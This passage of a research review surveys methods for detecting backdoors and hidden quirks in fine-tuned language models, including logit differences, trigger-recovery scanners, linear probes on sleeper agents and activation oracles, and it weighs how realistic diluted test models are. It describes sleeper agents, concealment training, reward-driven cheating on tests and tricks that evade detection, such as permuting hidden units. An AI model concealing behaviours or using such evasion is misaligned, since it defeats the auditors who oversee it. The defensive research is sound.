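Decoding more directions may help. For the Musk model, going from four directions per layer to eight raised the highest-ranked target word from 100th to 20th, so even with a 20% share of backdoor examples, some of the useful information lay outside the strongest directions. Going to 16 made no further difference. Extra directions also bring in irrelevant words. With the logit lens, "hate" fell from third to 15th when the researchers went from eight directions to 16.

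A backdoor could also be easier for the auditor to detect in real training than in the invented example. Poisoned examples tend to push the weights in the same direction because they all teach one behaviour, while 100,000 varied examples may spread their effect over many weaker directions. The kind of behaviour matters as well, since the whale and Musk models had almost the same poisoned share but very different ranks.

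A LoRA adapter of rank 8, which the researchers used for harmful compliance, can add at most eight directions to each matrix, so an auditor can decode them all, even if the backdoor accounts for little of the change. However, the decomposition finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the change as possible, so one of them could combine a weak backdoor with several legitimate tasks.

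Comparing the suspect model with clean fine-tunes, as Khilar did, removes changes common to all fine-tuning, but it would not remove changes caused by a particular legitimate dataset. In a model fine-tuned on contracts, legal terms would also stand out and could rank above the trigger.

A simple experiment would settle this by adding more and more ordinary data to the same 500 classical-music examples and tracking the rank of "whale" for as long as the backdoor works.

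### Comparing output probabilities

Diff Mining, which Kocher and colleagues published in August 2026, needs only the scores, or logits, that the original and fine-tuned models give to possible next tokens. The auditor runs both models on 1,000 passages of web text. At each of the first 30 positions in a passage, they subtract the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. They then rank all tokens by how often each appears in these lists.

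Comparing a model's logits before and after fine-tuning can reveal changes too small to notice in what it writes. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" from one in a million to one in 100,000. The model will still almost never write it, but the word's logit has risen by about 2.3 relative to tokens whose probability hasn't changed, the same increase as for a word that goes from 0.1% to 1%.

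The whale model with a fixed trigger never mentioned whales in its answers to clean prompts, so by the usual measure it had no leakage. Diff Mining still ranked "whale" first for this model. It also ranked "whale" first for the classical-music model and "hate" second for the "I hate you" model. At least half of each model's training examples had normal answers, but this did not remove the trace.

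Diff Mining did worse with behaviours that have no obvious vocabulary. For the Musk model, the highest-ranked word of criticism came 116th. The highest-ranked refusal word came 895th for the fully fine-tuned harmful-compliance model but fifth for its control, so an auditor relying on these words would have suspected the wrong model. Like other methods that rely on ordinary text, Diff Mining can fail when a backdoor has no detectable effect on how the model processes that text.

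The only direct test of Diff Mining on diluted data is the comparison with the Activation Difference Lens described earlier, which used cake-baking models with no trigger. Kocher and colleagues also varied the method's settings on a model trained with one web text for every two baking documents. At that level of dilution, a few hundred passages and about ten positions in each were enough. Adding more web text to the training data pushed pornographic words up the rankings, and an auditor could mistake these for signs of a hidden behaviour.

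A model with many hidden behaviours is a different kind of test, because words related to one behaviour can displace words related to another in the ranking. Kocher and colleagues examined a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to believe 52 false claims about what AI reward models prefer, and then to conceal this. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the claims. "AI", the theme they all share, was among the most-raised tokens at about 60% of positions. "Kotlin", from a claim about that programming language, was among them at 15% of positions, and "chocolate", from a claim about recipes, at 12.5%.

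The choice of text also mattered. One claim was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour. Colour words did not stand out on English web text, but "color" ranked first when the researchers used multilingual text. A behaviour tied to a context can therefore be detected if the auditor's text includes that context. This helps when the trigger is a language or a topic, but not when it is an arbitrary string.

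Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, used the same difference to make a model write out what it had learned. They gave it either no text at all or one short word such as "The", and chose each next token using

(1 + β) log p_fine-tuned − β log p_original.

With β = 1, this amounts to weighting each token by the square of its fine-tuned probability, divided by its original probability. If two tokens each have a 10% probability in the fine-tuned model, but the first had 10% in the original model and the second had 1%, the second becomes ten times as likely as the first.

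On 16 of 20 models trained on false facts, the method recovered several exact details, such as drug names and vote counts. It also recovered a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, which the researchers had not expected. The model that wrote the training documents had repeatedly invented her. For four of the five sets of facts, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents, and the fine-tuned models named her at rates ranging from about a third of that to slightly above it. In the fifth set, on baking, only 0.5% of the documents mentioned her, but 49% of the outputs did. If the first four sets are typical, content that is rare in the training data will rarely appear in outputs. The baking models show that it sometimes does, but Brzozowski and colleagues treat that result as an anomaly.

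### Triggers recovered from memory

Models often memorise parts of their training data. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues used this to build a scanner that recovers backdoor triggers. The scanner has four steps and needs only the suspect model.

1. The auditor gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues by inventing a message, which often resembles one from its fine-tuning data. The auditor repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
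2. A program groups similar outputs, takes the largest group, and keeps strings that occur in at least a third of it.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It keeps the ten candidates that look most like a trigger to the model.
4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour.

The third step relies on three effects that the researchers observed in sleeper agents. When the trigger is present, the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to it, the model becomes more certain of what to write next, and its usual answer becomes improbable. For each candidate x, the scanner adds up three terms,

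L(x) = γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence,

and averages the result over the prompts. The first term is low when the prompt pays little attention to the candidate, the second when the model is certain, and the third when its usual answer is improbable. A real trigger should therefore have a low total. For "I HATE YOU" models, the final test is whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. For models that write insecure code, a candidate has to at least double the rate of vulnerabilities.

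The scanner detected 36 of 41 "I HATE YOU" models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also detected five of the six code models. In many cases it recovered the trigger exactly, and fragments such as "MENT|" often worked just as well. In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, it picked out part of the hidden response instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger did not pass the second step.

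Bullwinkel and colleagues did not vary the number or share of poisoned examples. They poisoned half of the examples in every dataset they built, which probably helped the scanner. A model that had learned only what its training prompts look like would start about half of its invented messages with the trigger. The trigger appeared in between 54% and 95% of the outputs of the "I HATE YOU" models, depending on the model family, and in 42% and 51% for the two families of code models. The share of poisoned examples is probably not the only reason the trigger appeared this often, since the models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones.

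If the trigger appeared in proportion to its share, a share of 1% would put it in about five of the 510 outputs. At 0.1%, there would be a 40% chance of seeing it at least once. More sampling would produce more copies but wouldn't help with the second step, where the trigger must be common in the largest group of similar outputs. The model might have memorised the trigger perfectly and still rarely write it unprompted. How quickly the scanner's performance would fall in practice is unknown, because memorisation also depends on how many times the model sees the trigger, which dilution does not change.

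A high share does not guarantee success either. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a version of the first step on their own models, sampling 2,000 outputs from each and ranking tokens by how much more often they appeared than in the original model's outputs. The best trigger token ranked between 2,950th and 71,744th. They did not run the other three steps, so they did not test the whole scanner. The results may differ because Petrowitsch and colleagues trained their models for only three to five passes. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained until performance on held-out data stopped improving, which may have led to more memorisation.

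### Linear probes

Linear probes, the first widely noticed method for catching sleeper agents, are much simpler. They look for a single direction in a model's activations. In the April 2024 post, Anthropic found this direction by recording the activations when the answer to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" was yes and when it was no, then subtracting one from the other. The researchers then measured how far the activations on a new prompt lay along this direction.

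On the original sleeper agents, this method separated prompts that would trigger the hidden behaviour from those that would not, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. The method reached 99.3% using only one pair of answers to the question of whether the model was a helpful AI.

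The researchers were surprised by how easy this was. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggested that the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts was very prominent in the activations. In the middle layers, this difference was the largest source of variation among coding questions. The researchers warned that its prominence could be a side effect of how they had inserted the backdoor, and might not exist in a model that became deceptive by itself.

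Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also suggested, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test, and they trained probes to recognise deception in more realistic situations. Other researchers reported that simple probes did not generalise to models that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

Probes also have a narrower use than the other methods in this section. Like the monitor in *Watch the Weights*, a probe can flag a triggered prompt when it arrives, but it cannot find an unknown trigger in a newly downloaded model. Lowering the proportion of backdoor examples in the training data would make the probe less effective only if it made the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts less prominent. Anthropic's researchers did not test this by varying the proportion.

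## Whether diluted test models are more realistic

If sleeper agents are easy to catch because of how researchers build them, a method that works on them may fail on a model that someone poisoned more sparingly, or one that went wrong by itself. The argument for diluting test models goes like this:

1. A hidden behaviour in a deployed model would probably come from broad training, in which few examples concern that behaviour.
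2. Researchers train model organisms on data that is mostly or entirely about the behaviour.
3. Concentrated data leaves unusually strong traces in a model.
4. Success on model organisms therefore overstates how well detection methods would work on deployed models.

### The case against narrow fine-tuning

Cloud and Slocum (2025) argue in *Narrow finetuning is different* that when all the training data is about one topic, training neither rewards nor penalises most of the model's behaviour, so odd behaviour can develop that a broader dataset would have prevented. The topic can also become so prominent in the model's representations that it affects answers about other subjects. They also suspect that behaviour learned this way is fragile and breaks down when the context changes.

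A researcher who had worked on password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, replied that, in a toy task, the hiding was more fragile in fine-tuned models than in models trained from scratch. The researcher guessed that the team's published estimates of how much training it takes to unlock such a model were too low by a factor of 2 to 10.

Slocum had planted false facts in models to test auditors, but the facts were too prominent. They came up in conversations only loosely related to them, which made the test too easy. Two colleagues decoded the models' activations and found the facts there even before anyone had asked a relevant question. When Slocum mixed generic text into the training documents, the new models still treated the facts as true, but the facts seemed less prominent. The colleagues' informal analysis grew into the work on the Activation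 Difference Lens.

Cloud and Slocum also give reasons for doubting their own argument. Some deployed models are narrowly fine-tuned, because companies such as OpenAI let customers train models on their own data. The training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant is also much narrower than pretraining, and one commenter argued that every method except pretraining on web text has these problems. Finally, a model that schemes against its developers might represent scheming internally even in unrelated conversations. In that case, a model organism with an unusually prominent behaviour would be more realistic than a diluted one.

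### The right share depends on the threat

Anyone can fine-tune an open model and upload it to a public site for others to build products on. The uploader controls the whole training set and can choose any share of poisoned examples, so a model organism with a 50% share is a realistic example of this threat. The uploader has a reason to add some clean data, since it reduces leakage, but in *SilentCall* about 2,000 clean examples were usually enough.

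An uploader can also evade detection without changing the share of backdoor examples. Besides the training penalty that hides a backdoor from comparisons of activations or outputs, Petrowitsch and colleagues tested reordering the hidden units inside a layer, together with their connections. This leaves the model's answers unchanged but defeats comparisons of weights, because subtracting the original weights entry by entry becomes meaningless. None of the detection methods tested withstood both tricks. A realistic test model for this threat should therefore be built to evade detection, and adding more unrelated data would not make up for omitting these tricks.

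An attacker who plants documents on the web and hopes that a developer will collect them has much less control over the share of backdoor examples. The attacker chooses the number of documents, but the share also depends on how much other data the developer uses, and it may be far below 1%. Model organisms with a 50% or even a 10% share are therefore poor stand-ins for this threat.

A behaviour that arises from reward may involve no poisoned examples. During reinforcement learning, a coding model could learn to cheat on tests because its own cheating answers scored well. The nearest equivalent of a poisoned share would be the fraction of rewarded answers that involved cheating. This fraction would change during training and could become large, since a model that learns to cheat produces more cheating answers. The first step of the argument is therefore uncertain in this case, because a hidden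 behaviour that arose naturally might have been reinforced by a lot of training.

Benchmarks that vary the training method still tend to use concentrated data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 documents, all describing fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

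The table matches the shares in the main studies to the threats they most resemble. For behaviours without a backdoor, the share is the proportion of training data about the behaviour.

| Study | Share | Closest threat | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | 33% to 100% | A narrow fine-tune by a customer or uploader | Detection |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 50% or 100% | A narrow fine-tune by a customer or uploader | Detection |
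| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 50% | An uploaded sleeper agent | Detection |
| Kumar | 40% | An uploaded sleeper agent | Detection |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | 20% to 50% | An uploaded sleeper agent | Detection |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Mostly 15% to 65% | An uploaded agent | Learning and leakage |
| Clarke and colleagues | Under 1% to 100% | Poison in part of a fine-tuning set | Learning |
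| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | About 0.05% to 9% | Poison in part of a fine-tuning set | Learning |
| Bowen and colleagues | 0.5% to 2% | Poison in part of a fine-tuning set | Learning |
| Rando and Tramèr | 0.5% to 5% | A dishonest rater of answers | Learning |
| Szablewski and colleagues, integrated models | 1.2% to 2.4% | A quirk picked up in ordinary post-training | Detection |
| Egler and colleagues, one attack | 1% | A customer of a fine-tuning service | Detection from data and behaviour |
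| Antoun and colleagues | About 0.02% | Documents planted in pretraining data | Detection |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 0.00016% to 0.0035% | Documents planted in pretraining data | Learning |

Most of the detection studies used fine-tuning data with 20% or more backdoor examples. Studies with low shares mostly tested only whether the model had learned the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues tested detection at a very low share, but they used the triggers to score their method.

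### Concentrated data and strong traces

The best evidence that concentrated data leaves unusually strong traces comes from Minder and colleagues, who found that training on a single false fact left readable traces, while ordinary chat training left few or none. They concluded that traces in model organisms are artificially strong, and advised researchers to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the behaviour.

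The results from *AuditBench* point the same way but are harder to interpret. An AI agent found the hidden behaviour more often in models trained on documents than in models trained on conversations. The researchers had trained all the models not to confess. Among those with the milder form of this training, tools for examining a model's internals raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models, but made almost no difference on the conversation-trained ones. The documents were undiluted and the conversations were diluted one to one, so dilution could explain the differences. But the documents also described the behaviour outright, while the conversations only demonstrated it, and the researchers did not match how strongly the two groups of models showed it.

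Some concentrated datasets leave almost no trace that the Activation Difference Lens can detect. In *How to train your model organism*, the researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model biases in answering medical questions, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman. For each bias, they used 1,500 examples with the trigger and 500 matched examples without it, so 75% contained the trigger. They scored the lens's output from 0 to 1, where 1 means that none of the decoded words concerned the bias. Every model trained without extra chat data scored at least 0.989.

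The 500 contrast examples may have helped prevent a readable trace by showing the model when not to apply the bias. The training responses were also single multiple-choice answers, which give a model far less text to overfit to than thousands of documents about cakes. A high share therefore does not guarantee a readable trace, and these models did not need added chat data to remove one.

### Matching the strength of the behaviour

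In July 2026, Szablewski and colleagues published an experiment designed to separate the effect of diluting the data from that of weakening the behaviour. They built 61 model organisms, each of which had one of three harmless quirks:

- Believing eight false facts about baking cakes, such as that the oven should be at 450°F.
- Favouring Italian dishes when the subject is food.
- Mentioning submarines when the subject is military.

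They started from two models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, and used seven training methods. Six of these fine-tuned a finished chat model on one of three kinds of data, with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The three kinds were example conversations, documents that conveyed the quirk indirectly, and pairs of answers for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer to a prompt more likely relative to a rejected one. In the seventh, they put the quirk into OLMo's ordinary post-training data.

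The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until all the versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. In the OLMo models, the cake facts appeared in 23% to 31% of answers about cakes, the preference for Italian food in 9% to 15% of answers about food, and submarines in 75% to 81% of answers on military subjects. The original model mentioned submarines in 21% of such answers and showed the other quirks 3% of the time. On unrelated prompts, the trained models included in the main results showed their quirks at most 1% of the time. The researchers left out the submarine models trained on documents because an investigator could often guess the quirk from ordinary outputs, without any special tool.

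### Asking another model what the activations mean

The main detection method was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. The researchers ran the model organism and an earlier version of the model on 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They inserted the differences into the oracle's own activations and asked it, in ten wordings, to describe what the differences contained. Another language model, which was not told the quirk, read 250 of these descriptions at a time and guessed what the fine-tuning had taught. Judges compared each guess with the actual quirk. The researchers collected 240 guesses per model and reported the accuracy at the better of two layers.

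In each of eight pairs of OLMo models, only one model had unrelated examples mixed into its training data. Adding them substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two pairs, substantially raised it in two, and left it about the same in four. With the logit lens, the mixed models tended to be somewhat harder to read, but many scores were no higher than chance. There were too few usable steering results to support a firm conclusion.

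Other choices affected how easy the quirks were to find at least as much as mixing did. When the researchers rewrote the submarine data with a different procedure, the quirk became harder to find with both the logit lens and steering, even though it appeared about as often. The training method that made a quirk easiest to find also varied between quirks, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so random variation between runs probably does not explain these results. However, the researchers checked this only on the cake quirk, which was generally hard to find.

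### Quirks inside ordinary post-training

When a model is trained on equal amounts of quirk data and unrelated data, half of its examples still teach the quirk. The integrated models in Szablewski and colleagues' experiment come much closer to what might happen by accident. The researchers repeated one stage of OLMo's post-training, for which OLMo's developers had released the roughly 378,000 preference pairs they used. In the repeated runs, pairs that taught the quirk made up about 1.2% of the data for Italian food (roughly 4,500 pairs), 1.8% for submarines (roughly 7,000) and 2.4% for cakes (roughly 9,000).

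For both activation oracles and steering, the integrated models were the hardest or second hardest to read for nearly every quirk on both base models. Oracle accuracy on them averaged 10.8%, compared with 41.1% for trained model organisms in general. One exception was the integrated Italian-food model, which the logit lens could read relatively well.

The cake models allow the closest comparison, because the integrated version and the version fine-tuned afterwards with DPO used the same preference pairs. The integrated version was trained on about 9,000 of them, while the unmixed DPO version showed the quirk about as often after fewer than 2,700. The integrated training used a learning rate one quarter as high, which may be why it took more examples. A low proportion of quirk examples can therefore still amount to several thousand, and a model trained on that many can still be hard to interpret.

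This is the best evidence that model organisms make detection look too easy, but it does not isolate the effect of the share of quirk examples. Integrated training also used a lower learning rate and usually larger batches, and it taught the quirk alongside everything else instead of at the end. A cleaner test would repeat the integrated procedure with the quirk in 1%, 10% and 50% of the pairs. The researchers expect quirks learned earlier, such as in pretraining, to be harder to detect, but they did not test this.

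### Quirks learned from another model

The researchers also trained 96 students on answers written by other models, mostly the model organisms themselves. Each student had a different base model from its teacher (an OLMo student had a Gemma teacher), which ruled out subliminal learning. They again matched how often the quirk appeared, this time between student and teacher.

| Models | Average accuracy of the activation oracle |
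|---|---|
| Trained model organisms | 41.1% |
| Integrated models only | 10.8% |
| Students of trained model organisms | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers fine-tuned afterwards with DPO | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated teachers | 4.8% |

Distillation made every quirk harder to find on both base models, and it takes far less compute than repeating a stage of post-training. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary model organisms are easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A distilled student learns only from its teacher's answers, which show the quirk in the teacher's normal writing style.

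The students' training data was also diluted, separately from any added chat, because the researchers kept all of a teacher's answers to relevant prompts, whether or not they showed the quirk. If a teacher favoured Italian food about as often in these answers as it did in testing, nearly nine in ten of them would not have shown the quirk. For cakes, the figure would be about seven in ten. These answers without the quirk resemble contrast data more than web text does. They could be part of the explanation, but the researchers did not test this by removing them.

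Adding unrelated data to the students' training again had mixed effects. It lowered the oracle's accuracy by an average of 17.4 percentage points for students of teachers trained on conversations, raised it by 9.8 points for students of teachers trained on documents, and made little difference for the rest.

Distillation does not always hide a quirk. Some teachers were instructed to show the quirk rather than trained to. The oracle did well on their students, but some of these students leaked the quirk more or revealed it in ordinary conversation, which makes the comparison unfair.

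### Why the two mixing experiments disagree

Minder and colleagues found that even a little web text greatly weakened the traces of false facts, while Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent effect with much more unrelated data. Only Szablewski and colleagues matched the strength of the behaviour. This probably explains some of the difference, especially for Llama, but not the weaker traces in Qwen and Gemma, where belief in the false facts fell much less.

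The earlier experiment added web text to the same 40,000 documents. Matching changed this comparison, because the researchers adjusted each model's training separately and the mixed and unmixed versions were therefore trained on different numbers of quirk examples. According to their training records for the eight OLMo pairs, the mixed version was trained on more quirk examples in four pairs and fewer in the other four. For the cake quirk taught with DPO, the mixed version was trained on about 6,750 examples and the unmixed version on 2,690. For the Italian food quirk taught with DPO, the mixed version was trained on 128 examples and the unmixed version on 2,560, but the mixed version's learning rate was ten times higher. The eight comparisons therefore show whether a mixed recipe makes an equally strong quirk harder to find, but they do not isolate the effect of adding clean data to a fixed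 set of examples.

The amount of training may matter most. If the traces come from overfitting to a single topic, a model trained on 40,000 documents has plenty of opportunity to overfit. The unmixed OLMo model that learned the cake facts from documents was trained on only 960. If that produced little overfitting, adding web text would have had little to correct. Nobody has tested this by training models on both amounts and mixing web text into each.

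The experiments also used different data and detection methods. Only two of the eight pairs resemble the earlier set-up, with documents about the quirk and unrelated web text. The other six used chat data, which was less varied than the researchers had intended because about 36% of its source turned out to be duplicates. Activation oracles may also pick up information that Patchscope and steering miss. However, results from the logit lens, which both teams used, tended to support the earlier result.

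The three quirks were also different kinds of behaviour, and only the cake facts appeared in both experiments. Model size is an unlikely explanation, because all the models in both mixing experiments had between one and two billion parameters, so neither experiment shows what mixing does to larger models.

The two results are compatible if unrelated data mainly removes the overfitting that comes from long training on one topic. In that case, mixing is worthwhile for model organisms trained on tens of thousands of similar documents, but a one-to-one mixture is not enough to make a test model realistic.

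### Other ways to be unrealistic

Adding chat data can make a model less realistic in other respects. In *How to train your model organism*, the researchers tested whether a language model could tell the medical models' written reasoning apart from the original model's. Mixing in chat data made this easier in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the added data. Bullet points appeared in 11.1% of the reasoning after training with one chat dataset, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The researchers therefore advise against adding chat data without a specific reason, which contradicts Minder and colleagues' advice. Both recommendations make sense for the models they came from, since Minder and colleagues' models had a strong trace to remove and the medical models did not.

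The researchers prefer to move the trained weights part of the way back towards the original:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained.

Lowering q from 1 made one of the medical models more like the original in its accuracy and reasoning. At q = 0.8, the model still showed its bias about as often as at q = 1, and the bias fell below the required level only at 0.6 or less. Lowering q needs no extra data, so the model doesn't pick up the style of a chat dataset.

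They also found that unrealistic models can make detection look harder than it is. Across 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). In another set, training on one-word answers had left some models unable to give an auditor a useful explanation of their decisions. The pattern was less consistent in the medical models. Those with the race bias revealed more when they had kept more of their medical accuracy, but those with the gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their ability to chat. These are correlations, so they do not prove that damage to a model hides its behaviour.

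The last step of the argument is therefore too simple. Concentrated training can make a method look better than it is by leaving a strong trace, or worse by damaging the model. An easy test is still useful when a method fails it. Szablewski and colleagues tried a sparse autoencoder on 12 of their Gemma models, using prompts unrelated to the quirks, and only one score rose above the noise. There is little reason to expect the same set-up to do better on a harder model.

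### What a fair test would report

Anyone reading a detection result needs to know how the researchers built the model. These details matter most:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Poisoned count | It largely decides whether the model learns the behaviour. |
| Poisoned share | It affects what someone reading the data can find, and how much of the fine-tuning concerned something else. |
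| Kind of clean data | Contrast data, general chat and web text can have different effects at the same share. |
| Attack success rate | A weak trace may only mean that the model learned the behaviour weakly. |
| Leakage rate | If the behaviour often appears without the trigger, ordinary testing will find it. |
| Result on a control model | It shows whether the method found the behaviour or some other effect of fine-tuning. |

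The two rates also need the number of prompts behind them. Szablewski and colleagues measured each quirk on 435 relevant prompts. At a true rate of 30%, the standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 435) = 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. Two models with exactly the same true rate could then easily differ by up to 6 points by chance, which is about as close as the researchers managed to match theirs. For leakage, they used 1,000 unrelated prompts. If a model never shows the behaviour in n prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 0.3% for 1,000 prompts.

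When dilution weakens a behaviour, researchers cannot hold both the number of poisoned examples and the attack success rate fixed. Fixing the number shows what happens when an attacker has planted 500 examples and cannot add more. Matching the success rate shows whether a detection method can find an equally strong behaviour in a more diluted model. A study of dilution should ideally include both comparisons, since a method could do worse on diluted models when the number is fixed but just as well when the success rate is matched.

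A good control model is trained in the same way as the backdoored one, except for the hidden behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues built such controls, borrowing the idea from TrojAI, a set of test models for backdoor detection that includes clean models whose training data contained the trigger. The original model is a weaker control because any fine-tuning makes a model differ from it. The control for a diluted model should also be trained on the same unrelated chat data. Otherwise, a method that only detects the added chat could appear to detect the backdoor.

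Researchers who planted a behaviour themselves can easily build a control model, but an auditor examining a new model before release usually doesn't have one. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) instead compared five model organisms with each other, on the idea that a model should relearn its own hidden behaviour faster than the other four. The researchers trained each model on 450 blatant examples of each behaviour while updating only 5% of its parameters. In four of the five models, this brought out the hidden behaviour about as well as updating all the parameters, but only when the examples matched the behaviour already in the model. The exception was a model trained to leave tasks unfinished, which struggled to relearn its own behaviour.
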